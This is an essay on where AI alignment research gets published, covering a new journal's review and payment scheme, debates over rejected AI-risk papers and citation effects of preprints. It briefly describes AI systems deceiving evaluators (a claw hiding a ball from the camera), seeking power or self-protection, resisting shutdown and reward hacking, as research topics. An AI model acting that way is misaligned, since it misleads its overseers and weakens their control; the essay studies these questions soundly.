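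If it passes, the editors announce it publicly, and any researcher can volunteer to review it or suggest someone else. The author may suggest reviewers too, but an editor typically invites at most one of them. The editors are also experimenting with AI models that suggest reviewers. The editors make the final choice, and they judge volunteers on their research expertise, as they do other candidates.

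One drawback of the public announcement is that people can infer a rejection when a paper never appears. The founders point out that several machine-learning conferences already make rejections public, but philosophers and lawyers may be less used to this.

Reviewers know who the author is, because the preprint would reveal it, but the author doesn't know who they are. The review discussion is confidential. When the editors accept a paper, they publish the reviewers' names by default. Reviewers of rejected papers stay anonymous, but the author can make the discussion public if she thinks they were unfair. Naming reviewers only when a paper is accepted may make a doubtful reviewer more cautious about accepting a paper than about rejecting it. The founders acknowledge that a reviewer could still unfairly block a good paper and stay anonymous.

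Every accepted paper comes with a reviewer's abstract as well as the author's. The founders object that ordinary journals reduce days of expert work to a yes or no. At ODYSSEY, they told reviewers to describe specific weaknesses and leave the overall verdict to the reader.

Daniel Herrmann's abstract of a paper by Abram Demski shows how much an abstract written by someone else can add. Demski's paper is about updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before learning anything about its situation. He gives conditions under which an agent following the theory would have no reason to replace it. Herrmann explains the result, then warns that it depends on strong assumptions and that mathematicians may find the proofs "anticlimactic". He adds that the framework suits updateless theories better than their rivals, so it is less useful for deciding between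 them. A reader who isn't a decision theorist would have trouble working this out alone.

Authors don't have to agree with the reviewer abstract, but they may withdraw the paper if they can't accept it. The editors would first try hard to find a compromise, so a reviewer might soften a fair criticism.

The Alignment Journal's founders intend to let authors and reviewers use AI freely. According to the journal's post on the subject, editors may run a detector on submissions, but a high score will only prompt them to look more closely. The NeurIPS chairs rejected position papers partly on such scores, but editors of a journal with few submissions can read each one. Reviewers may also get a report from a commercial AI service, but only after they have written their own, so that it doesn't influence their first opinion.

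### What a reviewer would earn

The founders expect to pay most reviewers between $500 and $2,000 and to change the rates as they learn what works. Their tentative scale starts with $100 plus $20 a page, excluding appendices, so a review of a 20-page paper would start at $500. They would double that base for an excellent review, add $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline, and pay $300 for the reviewer abstract.

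| | Standard review in three weeks | Excellent review in two weeks, with the abstract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base pay | $500 | $500 |
| Doubling for quality | none | $500 |
| Speed bonus | $100 | $200 |
| Reviewer abstract | none | $300 |
| Total | $600 | $1,500 |

One excellent review with the abstract and two standard reviews would cost $2,700. The founders consider an average of about $3,000 a paper reasonable, compared with the $50,000 to $200,000 they estimate it costs to produce a typical American research paper.

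The pay scale rewards care more than speed, at least for a paper of this length. A reviewer who takes two extra weeks to turn a standard review into an excellent one loses $200 and gains $500. For a five-page paper, where the base pay is $200, the delay would cost the reviewer about as much as the better review earned.

Length also affects which fields can use the journal. A ten-page AIES paper would cost $300 per reviewer before bonuses, but a 70-page law review article would cost $1,500. The founders admit that editors on a budget would favor short papers, and think this can be appropriate because long papers take longer to review. That is reasonable when a long paper has a small result, but a paper that explains both a model and the relevant law to readers who know only one of them may need the extra pages. Editors would have to allow for that if they published such work.

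Payment has other risks. It can make people less willing to help for free, and the founders cite the Israeli day-care centers where more parents came late after the centers began fining them for it. A reviewer may resent the editor's judgment of quality or suspect that favorable reviews earn more. Outsiders might see the payments as a way for researchers to pocket charitable money. Some government employees and foreign students can't accept payment, so the founders would let reviewers send the money to a charity instead, which they admit is a much weaker incentive.

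### Which papers the editors want

The editors ask for a claim that would still matter if any particular AI model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. The claim can be a theorem or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". The paper must make correct claims, improve people's understanding of intelligent systems, and be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now.

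They especially welcome work that connects alignment with decision theory, game theory, mechanism design (the study of rules that lead self-interested people to a desired result) or moral philosophy. They also want negative results, such as refutations of published claims. Thornley's theorems would have been a very good fit, and Thorstad's reply might be too.

The subjects the editors are unlikely to review include human-AI interaction, security engineering, and the "societal impacts, ethics, and governance of AI", though they may consider these later. They also desk-reject position papers without a strong technical or conceptual contribution and surveys that don't synthesize the literature. They welcome interdisciplinary work only if it substantively advances understanding of AI, so relevance to alignment isn't enough.

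This rules out most of the cross-disciplinary papers described so far. *The Windfall Clause* and the law-following article are both about governance. Salib and Goldstein's model of conflict between humans and AI systems might interest the editors, but their article argues for a change in the law. The paper on incomplete contracts has a better chance, because it uses economics and law to explain why an AI system's objective is hard to specify.

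The founders' early plans were somewhat broader. In their first announcement, they said they were building a pool of reviewers with expertise in governance, among other subjects. The ILIAD proceedings had a looser rule, accepting any topic that deserved study and that no other venue could review much better. The organizers preferred an imperfect review to none. When someone asked about two interdisciplinary papers, one combining game theory with a physics theory of how networks connect, they said both sounded fine.

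The scope is narrower mainly because the editors need a good editor from a field to judge its papers, and because they worry about the journal's reputation. None of the six editors whose backgrounds are described above is primarily a lawyer. When a reader asked whether the journal would accept speculative philosophy, one of the founders replied that including fields with less objective standards was risky for a new technical journal, and that seeming even slightly soft could hurt it at first. He thought separate sections for mathematics, experiments and philosophy might help but would be hard to get right so early. He also conceded that there was no point in starting a journal that excluded the work that mattered.

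Starting with proofs is a sensible way for a journal to build a reputation. Mathematicians can check a proof and agree on whether it is correct, so the journal will publish fewer mistakes. But researchers who combine technical work with law or policy have to wait until the journal has built that reputation before they can publish in it.

### Why the liability paper would still need another venue

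The invented liability paper uses game theory and moral philosophy, which the editors welcome, but they would probably still desk-reject it. Its model would work just as well for two companies racing to sell a dangerous drug. The reply about small risks isn't specific to AI either, and the rule is plainly governance.

The author could instead write a paper about how much a developer can learn about the chance of a catastrophe from a system's smaller failures, and prove that some kinds of evidence can never support a probability as low as one in a thousand. That would be an impossibility result about AI systems, which is what the editors want, but the court's rule would become only an example in the introduction.

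This is a pity, because the reviewer abstract would suit the original paper well. A game theorist, a law professor and a philosopher could each explain which part they had checked. They might report that the equilibrium follows for two identical companies, that existing law gives courts little basis for charging for harm that hasn't happened, and that none of them could say where the one-in-a-thousand figure would come from. The ILIAD organizers also thought reviewers could use the abstract to tell readers how unsure they were about a paper outside their expertise.

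Other venues might take the paper. Cambridge Core's *Editorial board* lists the legal scholar Simon Chesterman and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh on the board of a journal on AI law and governance. The paper's rule would be on topic there, but the editors would still have to find someone to check its model.

Another option is The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate research in public, mostly in economics and policy. One of its leaders, David Reinstein, co-wrote the Alignment Journal's plans. In April, The Unjournal's team asked in *Team Discussion* (2026) whether to set up a faster, lighter way to evaluate work on AI governance. The team also raised the possibility of covering more technical safety research without duplicating the Alignment Journal. Readers could learn from such an evaluation what experts thought of the liability paper, but its author would still need a journal if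 her university counted only journal articles.

### Older objections to a safety journal

People had suggested an academic journal for AI safety several times before. In one online discussion, the arguments in favor were that it would raise the status of the work, improve peer review, and let academics write about safety without pretending to write about something else. The main argument against it was that it would isolate safety research from the rest of machine learning. Much of this research already appeared at the best machine-learning conferences, where other researchers would see it, and journals count for far less than conferences in that field. One participant found the argument against a journal decisive, because status takes a long time to build and better peer review was a "mirage".

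Another suggestion was a safety conference without official proceedings, so that authors could still submit their papers to NeurIPS. NeurIPS can't publish a paper that the Alignment Journal has already published.

The founders have a partial answer to this, because they mostly want papers that would do badly at those conferences. They desk-reject new benchmarks and training methods judged mainly by performance, which have a much better chance at NeurIPS. Authors can also publish at a conference first and send the journal a substantially extended version. This wouldn't help an author who chose the journal because it was friendlier, when their theory paper could have got into NeurIPS. Few people outside the field would likely see that paper.

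A new journal also takes time and attention from other venues. Its reviewers could have reviewed conference papers instead, and readers have one more place to check. The founders admit that the project could fail, waste researchers' time or create a "status-chasing bottleneck". They plan to continue only if researchers find it useful and the editors still think it does some good that wouldn't happen otherwise. Paying reviewers may bring in new effort, or it may just attract the same few experts who already review for other venues.

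The worry that insiders would be certifying one another's work is harder to answer. The founders' reply is to recruit reviewers from adjacent fields, and they're developing AI tools partly for this purpose. An editor who looks for reviewers through citations and colleagues tends to find people already connected to the author. The founders hope a language model can find, say, an economist who has studied the same problem under another name. The editor can ignore bad suggestions. Paying reviewers could also help, because a skeptical outsider would be less likely to consider reviewing for an unknown journal a waste of time.

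Outside reviewers can show that a proof is wrong or that an economist published the result decades ago. They have less say in whether the question was worth answering, because the editors judge a paper's value by whether alignment researchers should read it. Volunteers may have a similar bias, since people who offer to review a paper on superintelligence probably already take the idea seriously. The founders accept that volunteers won't be a typical sample, but think they are probably less biased than reviewers suggested by the author. The founders have promised to publish turnaround times, reviewers' workload and authors' satisfaction. They could also publish the share of reviewers who had never worked on alignment before.

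## Were papers turned away for poor fit or weak argument?

In *An alignment journal coming soon*, the Alignment Journal's founders say they want work that doesn't have "the right shape" for a machine-learning conference. They assume conferences turn such work away because of the kind of paper it is. A skeptic would say many of the papers weren't good enough.

People who blame poor fit think that reviewers lacked the background to judge the work. A machine-learning reviewer expects a theorem or an experiment and has no accepted way to grade an argument about systems that nobody has built. A philosopher may not know which assumptions about those systems are realistic. A reviewer who can't follow half of a paper has little reason to recommend it, because selective venues reject most papers and nobody will blame her for rejecting one more. A new subject also has little literature of its own,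 so a reviewer can always say that the author ignored earlier work in the reviewer's own field. If this is right, very good and very bad papers on AI risk could get similar rejection letters.

People who blame weak argument think peer review worked. Many early authors had no training in the fields they submitted to and were used to readers who already agreed with them. They rediscovered old ideas under new names, and their arguments sometimes skipped a step. A referee who could identify the missing citation and the step that failed had enough background to judge the paper. Rejected authors in every field also often think the reviewer misunderstood them.

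A paper can be turned away for both poor fit and weak argument, since a reviewer may find a real mistake and also care about something that doesn't matter for the paper's purpose.

### Where the early papers appeared

Quite a few works on AI risk were formally published before 2016, so editors were not refusing the whole subject. Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*, which argues that AI systems of many designs would try to protect themselves and acquire resources, appeared in 2008 in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The same year, Oxford University Press published Eliezer Yudkowsky's chapter on AI as a global risk in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. David Chalmers's *The Singularity*, about what might happen if AI systems could design better AI systems, came out in the *Journal of Consciousness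 Studies* in 2010, and the journal later printed more than two dozen responses. In 2015 *Physica Scripta*, a physics journal, published Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy's survey of proposals for avoiding an AGI catastrophe. *AI & Society* published *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

The LessWrong Wiki's list of venues includes eleven journals and 25 example papers, some published after 2016. Three of the papers appeared in *Minds and Machines*. Two of those describe worries about superintelligence and ways to contain it, and the third compares "AI doomsayers" to a school of theologians. *Informatica* published a special issue on the subject.

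So this work did get published, but some of these venues are strange places for it. A survey of AI safety proposals has no obvious connection with physics, and its appearance in a physics journal suggests that no journal was a natural fit.

The same record also partly supports the skeptics, because several early papers didn't have to get past a skeptical specialist. The AGI conference brought together people who already thought AGI was worth building. Bostrom, who shared Yudkowsky's concerns, co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Chalmers was already among the best-known philosophers of mind, so the publication of his article is weak evidence of how an unknown author would have done.

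The LessWrong Wiki list can't show how often editors rejected papers, because whoever compiled it recorded only successful submissions. It leaves out work on the safety of narrower AI systems, and its conference section contains only a reminder to fill it in. According to a later copy of the page, nobody has updated it since 2018.

Two papers on shutting down AI systems provide some of the missing evidence about conferences. Nate Soares and colleagues presented *Corrigibility* at a workshop of the AAAI conference in 2015. It was an early statement of the shutdown problem, which Thornley later took to philosophers. In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Armstrong published *Safely Interruptible Agents* at a selective conference on uncertainty in AI. They proved that people could interrupt some standard learning algorithms without teaching them to avoid interruption. Reviewers in the field accepted the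 topic when it came with a result about algorithms they knew.

### What ten conferences accepted

The record since 2020 is much easier to measure. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) analyzed 69,290 papers with usable abstracts from the main tracks of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. The other three, AIES, FAccT and a smaller meeting called EAAMO, cover ethics and society. Silva and Oduro wanted to know whether AI safety researchers deal with harm to Black communities, and they conclude that these researchers don't. They first had to identify the safety papers, and their count of those papers is also relevant to whether conferences excluded such work.

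Silva and Oduro used a language model to classify each paper by its title and abstract as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. They defined safety narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They instructed the model to keep doubtful cases, which left 3,172 possible safety papers. They then used a related model to rate how central safety was to each paper and dropped those in which it was only a minor topic, leaving 2,182. The figure for 2021 and 2022 is that total minus the years they report separately.

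| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021–22 | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

These labels are fairly reliable, though less so for borderline papers. Another company's model gave the same label for 98% of papers on whether to keep them as safety or ethics, but for only 85% on whether the concern was central. One of the two researchers read the 34 sampled papers whose labels differed on centrality, and agreed with the original label on 29. How safety is defined matters more than these errors. Of 1,882 papers that an earlier study had labeled as safety, Silva and Oduro's model put only 27% in that class, mostly because the earlier study also counted work on robustness and similar topics.

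Measured by share of accepted papers, the three ethics conferences have been about as open to safety work as the seven machine-learning and language conferences. Safety papers were 3.7% of everything the ethics conferences accepted, compared with 3.1% at the other seven. In 2025 the shares were 5.9% and 6.4%. The machine-learning and language conferences published 97.1% of the safety papers, and the ethics conferences only 63, because the ethics conferences accept far fewer papers overall.

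The main conferences now accept many AI safety papers, but most of these need expertise in only one field. Three topics make up 72% of the safety papers: interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and training models to behave as intended. Nearly 94% of the safety papers rely on automated metrics. Only 28 of the 2,182 are mainly about policy, forecasting or the welfare of AI systems, though the ethics class contains another 183 on governance and law. Agent foundations, the most theoretical topic, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Conferences accepted about as many of these papers as before (six in 2020 and about eight in 2025), but the rest of the subject grew enormously.

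These counts include only accepted papers. If safety researchers submitted 100 papers in 2020 and 5,000 in 2025 (invented figures), the acceptance rate would have fallen from 34% to about 26%. The counts also leave out workshops, journals and preprints, where much of the cross-disciplinary work appears. With 28 policy papers accepted in six years, reviewers could have rejected hundreds of others, or researchers could have sent them elsewhere.

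### A referee who published his report

Authors and referees rarely release the reviews that would show why a particular paper was rejected. The best exception is the case of Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), who both worked at MIRI, outside any university. *Functional Decision Theory* proposed a new account of rational choice, and they submitted it to a philosophy journal, which rejected it. One of the referees, Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, then published much of his report in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He doesn't normally publish his reports, but Yudkowsky and Soares were well known outside academia and he wanted to explain why philosophers resist their theory.

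Under causal decision theory, the most popular view, an agent should consider what each available act would bring about. Under functional decision theory, the agent should instead consider what would be true if the theory itself recommended that act. The difference matters when other people can predict what the agent will do.

Suppose a blackmailer demands $1,000 from people who would lose $1 million if he exposed them. He predicts their reactions very well, so he approaches 90% of those who would pay and only 0.01% of those who would refuse. (These numbers are invented.) On average, people who would pay lose $900 and people who would refuse lose $100, so functional decision theory recommends refusing. Schwarz calls this advice "insane" because someone who has already received the demand must lose either $1,000 or $1 million, and it is too late for her to avoid the blackmail.

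He admitted that neither side could prove this to the other, and he didn't hold it against the paper. He is rarely convinced even by published papers. He asks whether a paper makes a significant point, is clearly written, places itself correctly in the existing literature and supports its main claims with coherent arguments. In his view, this paper met only the first of these criteria.

One of Schwarz's complaints was that Yudkowsky and Soares hadn't settled what their theory says. Sometimes they asked what would happen if the agent performed an act, and sometimes what would happen if the theory recommended it. For example, a predictor might leave a box empty because she expects you to take a second box as well. If you can see that it's empty, you would ordinarily say that taking only that box would get you nothing, but Yudkowsky and Soares seemed to say that it would get you a million dollars.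 Schwarz suggested how to state the theory without this claim and listed the passages that would have to change.

Schwarz also thought the theory lacked an essential part, a way to work out what would follow if it recommended something other than what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged that they didn't know how to do this. What the theory recommends in a given situation is a mathematical fact, so supposing a different recommendation means supposing an impossibility. Schwarz pointed out that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from an impossibility, including that the box contains a million dollars and that it contains a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares had also claimed that they could easily adapt a well-known theorem that derives causal decision theory from simpler conditions on preferences, but Schwarz argued that their theory breaks the theorem's first two conditions.

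Yudkowsky and Soares often wrote that their agents "outperform" others. Schwarz objected that this depends on how one measures performance, and that their definition of a fair test seemed tailored to their theory. They also hadn't mentioned very similar earlier proposals by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier, and had ignored almost all the detailed versions of causal decision theory they were criticizing.

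This is strong evidence for the weak-argument explanation in this case. Schwarz knew the subject very well, and a reader can check most of his complaints against the paper. The journal also took the paper seriously. The authors had already revised it once, and Schwarz recommended another revision, but the editors decided that too many problems remained. He thought it could probably have been published after a few more rounds of revision. He denies that the paper was rejected because its authors were outsiders, but he can't be a neutral judge of that, and he can't know everything the editors considered.

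*A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory*, on LessWrong, describes some of Schwarz's criticisms as unfair or wrong. A commenter on his blog argued that if the predictor never errs, nearly all of the cases in which functional decision theory does worse are impossible. Schwarz answered that he meant a predictor who sometimes errs. This debate is about whether the theory is true, but journals can be right to reject a paper even if its theory is true.

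A better defense is that the two sides have different aims. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* says that many people have noticed this, and treats it as a way to resolve the deadlock. An engineer choosing a rule for an artificial agent cares about the rule's results over the agent's whole lifetime, including the blackmail that never happens because the agent would refuse. A philosopher may only be asking which choice is rational now. If the referee was answering the philosopher's question, he judged the paper by the wrong standard.

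Schwarz also considered the engineer's question of which kind of agent to build. He granted that selfish agents might do better over their lives with functional decision theory in a world like ours. But he would still build an agent that follows causal decision theory, and give it concern for others or enough pride to refuse blackmailers. So he understood the paper's aim. The difference between that aim and his own may explain why he cared so much about the exact meaning of English conditionals, but it doesn't excuse the paper's omission of relevant literature.

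The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, sympathized with the authors' wider concerns but also rejected the theory. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he observed that many people in the rationality community take it very seriously, that academic decision theorists don't, and that the academics had rarely explained why in public.

### The same theory in a leading journal

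Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein then defended functional decision theory in another paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which the Journal of Philosophy published in 2020.

Levinstein and Soares start from a problem that decision theorists had discussed since the 1970s. Death tells a man in Damascus that they will meet tomorrow. The man can stay or flee to Aleppo, but Death has already predicted where he will be and is almost never wrong. Under causal decision theory, the man should flee if he expects to stay, and stay if he expects to flee. Under functional decision theory, he should stay, because Death will have predicted whatever the theory recommends and fleeing would only add a journey.

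Neither the theory nor Soares's employer made publication impossible, even in one of the most selective journals in philosophy. Soares may have needed an insider like Levinstein to present his ideas in terms philosophers would recognize, which would support the poor-fit explanation, or Levinstein may have helped to write a better paper. These explanations are hard to separate because philosophers judge a paper partly by which problem it starts from and whom it cites. The comparison is also limited to one pair of papers, read by different referees.

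MIRI's research also went through a review in which fit hardly mattered, because the reviewers didn't have to decide whether the papers suited a journal's readers. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) responded to twelve people who had assessed three recent MIRI papers for a possible Open Philanthropy grant. Four were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and eight were outside reviewers with relevant expertise. Open Philanthropy still reported strong reservations about the research, though it gave MIRI $500,000 for other reasons. The next year it made a much larger grant, partly because a machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of a different MIRI paper. Expert readers could apparently tell MIRI's stronger papers from its weaker ones.

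### "Too speculative"

The best-known rejection at a machine-learning conference is harder to interpret. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argued in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that future AI systems trained by current methods could learn to deceive people and seek power. ICML rejected the paper for its 2023 meeting.

Ngo's account of the decision survives in *Richard Ngo submits rationalist mythology as ICML conference paper*, a post on a Reddit forum that mocks the rationalist community. He said that ICML allowed position papers but had found the paper's main concerns too "speculative", which made it "unpublishable" without more "objectively established technical work". The reviewers reportedly liked the paper, but the chair overruled them. If so, the machine-learning researchers who read it most closely thought it good enough, so their background wasn't the problem.

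The Reddit poster defends the rejection by quoting ICML's criteria, under which reviewers judged results on how far authors had objectively established them "and/or their potential for scientific and technological impact". The poster thought the paper plainly failed. But "and/or" allows a paper to qualify on potential impact alone, and an argument that current training methods could produce dangerous systems would have a large impact if it were right. The criteria didn't specify how much evidence such a warning needs, so the chair had to decide.

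The argument was open to objection. *What misalignment looks like as capabilities scale*, the forum report behind the paper, starts with behavior that researchers had observed. One system that was supposed to grab a ball learned to put its claw between the ball and the camera, so that it looked to human evaluators as if it had succeeded. The next step is that a system that understood its own training could deceive people more deliberately. The last is that very capable systems would apply their goals on a much larger scale than in training, and would therefore seek power. The report supports this last step mainly by reasoning about how systems generalize and by comparing them with humans, who evolved in small groups and now pursue goals across the world.

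A machine-learning reviewer is well qualified to doubt that last step. Humans are a single example, and a system could learn a goal with limits. The report considers such limits but sees little reason to expect them to last. A footnote adds that the more implausible the report's claims seem, the more surprising and concerning it is that nobody has published a comprehensive rebuttal. Forum readers might take this as a challenge to write one, but an ordinary referee expects the author to prove the case.

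ICLR accepted the paper for its 2024 conference. Ngo and colleagues still called it a position paper, and its abstract still discussed "hypothetical AGI systems". They had posted a revised version on September 1, 2023, a few months after the rejection, so the argument may have improved. Opinion had also changed, and the topic probably seemed less eccentric after hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement in May 2023 that AI posed a risk of human extinction. Or the authors may have been luckier with their reviewers.

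Conference chairs sometimes reject good papers for poor fit. In *Reflecting on the Inaugural NeurIPS Position Paper Track*, NeurIPS (2025) told authors that some excellent papers with high scores were rejected because they focused too much on technical implementation or needed "specialized expertise that might limit broader engagement". In an earlier update, the NeurIPS chairs said they had desk-rejected papers promoting an author's own method because these belonged in the technical track. People read every paper at this stage, and the chairs checked each desk rejection a second time.

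A cross-disciplinary paper can look much like the ones that promoted a method. If it uses a new model to support a legal recommendation, it may seem too technical for the position track, and its result may be too small for the technical track. The chairs' posts don't identify the rejected papers, so it is unclear whether any were about AI risk.

### How much depends on the reviewers

Reviewers often disagree about the same paper, so different decisions at ICML and ICLR need no special explanation. In 2014 the organizers of NeurIPS sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on 43 of them, or 26%. Each committee accepted a little under a quarter of the papers, so they would have disagreed on about 35% if they had chosen at random. Each rejected more than half of the papers the other accepted. The organizers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees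 disagreed on 23%, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

An author therefore can't conclude much from one rejection or one acceptance. But a long run of rejections is unlikely to be bad luck. If twenty papers each have a one-in-four chance of acceptance, the probability that all twenty are rejected is about 0.3%. Such a run among good papers on AI risk would be evidence of either prejudice or a fault the papers share.

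Some evidence suggests that unusual work has a harder time getting into leading journals. In *Bias against novelty in science* (2017), Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan studied research articles from 2001 across the sciences. They called an article novel if its references combined journals that no earlier article had cited together, and gave more weight to combinations of journals that were far apart. About one article in nine made a new combination. The most novel articles tended to appear in journals with lower impact factors, even though they were more likely to become very highly cited in the long run. This is consistent with editors at leading journals undervaluing novelty, but the data include only published articles, so the researchers may have submitted to lower-impact journals from the start.

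*How journal rankings can suppress interdisciplinary research*, by Ismael Rafols and colleagues, examines how research is judged after publication. It compares three British centers for innovation studies, which draws on many fields, with three leading business schools. The centers' work was more interdisciplinary and scored worse on the list of journals that business schools use to judge research, because the list's top journals cover a narrower range of subjects. With citation measures that allowed for differences between fields, the centers no longer looked worse. Authors who know their department uses such a list have a reason to avoid cross-disciplinary work before they submit anything for review.

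A 2016 experiment by Kevin Boudreau and colleagues comes closer to testing whether reviewers without the right background are harsher. They had 142 medical researchers each score 15 randomly assigned grant proposals. The reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, which supports the poor-fit explanation, but they also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise. If reviewers of AI risk papers behave the same way, an author may do worse with the expert referee she asked for. Medical grant proposals are very different from arguments about AI, but Schwarz's report is at least consistent with expert referees being harsher.

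None of these studies looked at AI risk. The best general evidence on interdisciplinary papers still comes from Xiang and colleagues, because they had the rejected manuscripts as well as the published ones. They found only small differences in acceptance.

### Rejections that stay private

Nobody has similar data for AI risk, and the publicly known rejections are unusual. Schwarz published his report because Yudkowsky was famous, and people shared Ngo's complaint because he worked at OpenAI. Authors have a reason to publicize a review they think was unfair, but they usually fix the paper and say nothing if they think the referee was right, so public complaints make reviewers look worse than they are. But some authors never submit because they expect a rejection. This leaves no record, so they look the same as authors who prefer a forum or keep their work private.

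ICLR offers a partial way around this because it publishes the reviews of both accepted and rejected submissions. A researcher could collect several years of submissions on catastrophic risk and match each with an ordinary paper that received similar scores. If the chairs rejected the risk papers more often, reviewers' doubts about quality wouldn't explain the difference. If the risk papers had lower scores, specialists could read the reviews and count how many named a particular error and how many only called the work speculative or out of scope.

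This would show how one machine-learning conference treats submissions. Philosophy journals and law reviews don't publish their rejections, so an outside researcher would have to ask authors for their rejection letters, and would hear mostly from those who still felt wronged.

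## Did the gap cost authors citations and credit?

An author whose paper on AI risk wasn't published in a journal may have lost citations, credit or both, whatever the reason. These losses don't always go together, since an article in the *Philosophical Review* can help a philosopher get tenure even if hardly anyone cites it.

### How the indexes count preprints

An author's citation count depends on which database counts the citations. Google Scholar searches the web for anything that looks like scholarship, including preprints, theses and reports. Scopus and Web of Science, the two main subscription indexes, mainly cover selected journals, books and conference proceedings. Both now list some preprints, but Scopus excludes them from its citation metrics and Web of Science puts them in a separate index.

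Suppose, with invented numbers, that the liability paper exists only as a preprint and that 60 works cite it: 25 preprints, 20 conference papers and 15 articles in journals and law reviews. Google Scholar might find nearly all of them. Scopus might cover 25 of the conference papers and articles, and a patient searcher could find the citations in their reference lists. But the author's Scopus profile wouldn't count those citations, because the liability paper itself isn't in the main collection. If this is her only paper, a committee that looks her up there will see no citations.

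Papers with several versions cause more trouble. Google Scholar tries to combine the citations of a preprint and the later article. It usually succeeds when the title stays the same, but a new title can leave two records, each with part of the total. This could happen to Thornley's shutdown paper, whose subtitle changed before publication. Authors who notice can merge the records on their Google Scholar profiles.

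All versions of an arXiv paper share one identifier, so revisions don't split its citations. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues posted three versions of *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) between June 2019 and December 2021, and a citation of any of them counts towards the same paper. But the paper is also on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, and an index may miss citations that link there.

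The opposite can also happen, when the preprint hides the published article. In *Everyone Else Does It* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a professor with more than thirty years in the field complained that Google Scholar favors arXiv versions. She wanted people who found her papers to see that they had passed peer review. She still gets the citations, but some readers may think less of the work than they should.

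The choice of index used to affect how the whole field looked, and somebody who judged it by Scopus in 2020 would have missed much of the work that fell between disciplines. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched Web of Science, Scopus and Google Scholar for papers from 1985 to 2019. Web of Science had the fewest, and Google Scholar had many preprints of very uneven quality, so they designed their searches around Scopus. They found so few articles on AI governance that they thought it made no sense to rank the journals. They also warned that considerable interesting AI safety research appeared only on preprint servers or in blog posts and comments, which made people more likely to reinvent one another's ideas.

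### Two papers that stayed on arXiv

Some of the best-known work on AI safety found readers without a journal. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning, including reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Google's research site still lists the paper as an arXiv preprint. *Risks from Learned Optimization* examines when a trained model might itself become an optimizer (mesa-optimization), with an objective different from the one its developers trained it on. MIRI's page for the paper lists arXiv and the two forums, but no journal or conference.

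Both papers influenced other researchers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit *Concrete Problems* with defining a technical research agenda for the field. They also took their keywords for identifying safety papers from surveys that cover its five problems. Juric and colleagues collected their data less than eight months after Hubinger and colleagues posted their paper, but already called the mesa-optimizer an important concept for long-term research, though they considered its relevance to current practice unproven.

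Even a large difference in citations between these papers and similar ones at AIES wouldn't show whether arXiv or AIES was the better place to publish. One similar AIES paper is Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's on incomplete contracts, which came out in the same year as *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Any comparison would have to use totals from one index on one day, because counts keep rising and Google Scholar's are usually the highest.

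One reason is that the papers serve different purposes. *Concrete Problems* listed problems for others to work on, and anyone who took one up had a reason to cite it. Church, Chandrasekar and colleagues (2024), in *Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?*, point out that the most cited papers are often ones that help others make progress, such as surveys, datasets and textbooks. Machine-learning researchers have to learn some economics before they can use the paper on incomplete contracts, so it would have fewer potential readers wherever it appeared.

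People also choose the two arXiv papers as examples because they are famous. Most preprints are cited much less. Church and colleagues looked at about 101,000 arXiv papers from 2016, the year *Concrete Problems* appeared, and found that the median paper got two citations in its fourth year after publication. A fair comparison would include little-known AI risk preprints.

Finally, neither paper is cross-disciplinary in the sense used here, because a machine-learning researcher could assess most of either argument. They show that a technical paper on AI safety can do very well without a venue if it is on the server its readers check every day. The liability paper needs readers who use arXiv, SSRN and PhilArchive, and few people follow all three.

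### Whether a venue brings citations

Feldman, Lo and Ammar (2018), in *Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints*, tried to measure what early posting does for a paper. They analyzed 4,392 papers from 16 leading computer science conferences between 2007 and 2016. Every paper was on arXiv and every paper got into one of the conferences, but some authors posted before the conference had decided and others waited. (Decision dates were often hard to find, so Feldman and colleagues counted a paper as early if it was on arXiv within 28 days of the submission deadline.)

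The early papers had 65% more citations in the following calendar year, after adjusting for the conference, the time the paper had been on arXiv and how well known its authors were. The 95% confidence interval is about 41% to 94%. Feldman and colleagues emphasize that posting early may not have caused the difference, since authors might rush to post their best papers and hold back the weaker ones.

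This is less encouraging than it sounds for authors without a suitable venue, because the early papers appeared both on arXiv and at a top conference. The study included no papers that appeared only on arXiv. Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that about 77% of computer science preprints on arXiv eventually appear in a peer-reviewed venue, so most authors post a preprint as well as publishing in a reviewed venue.

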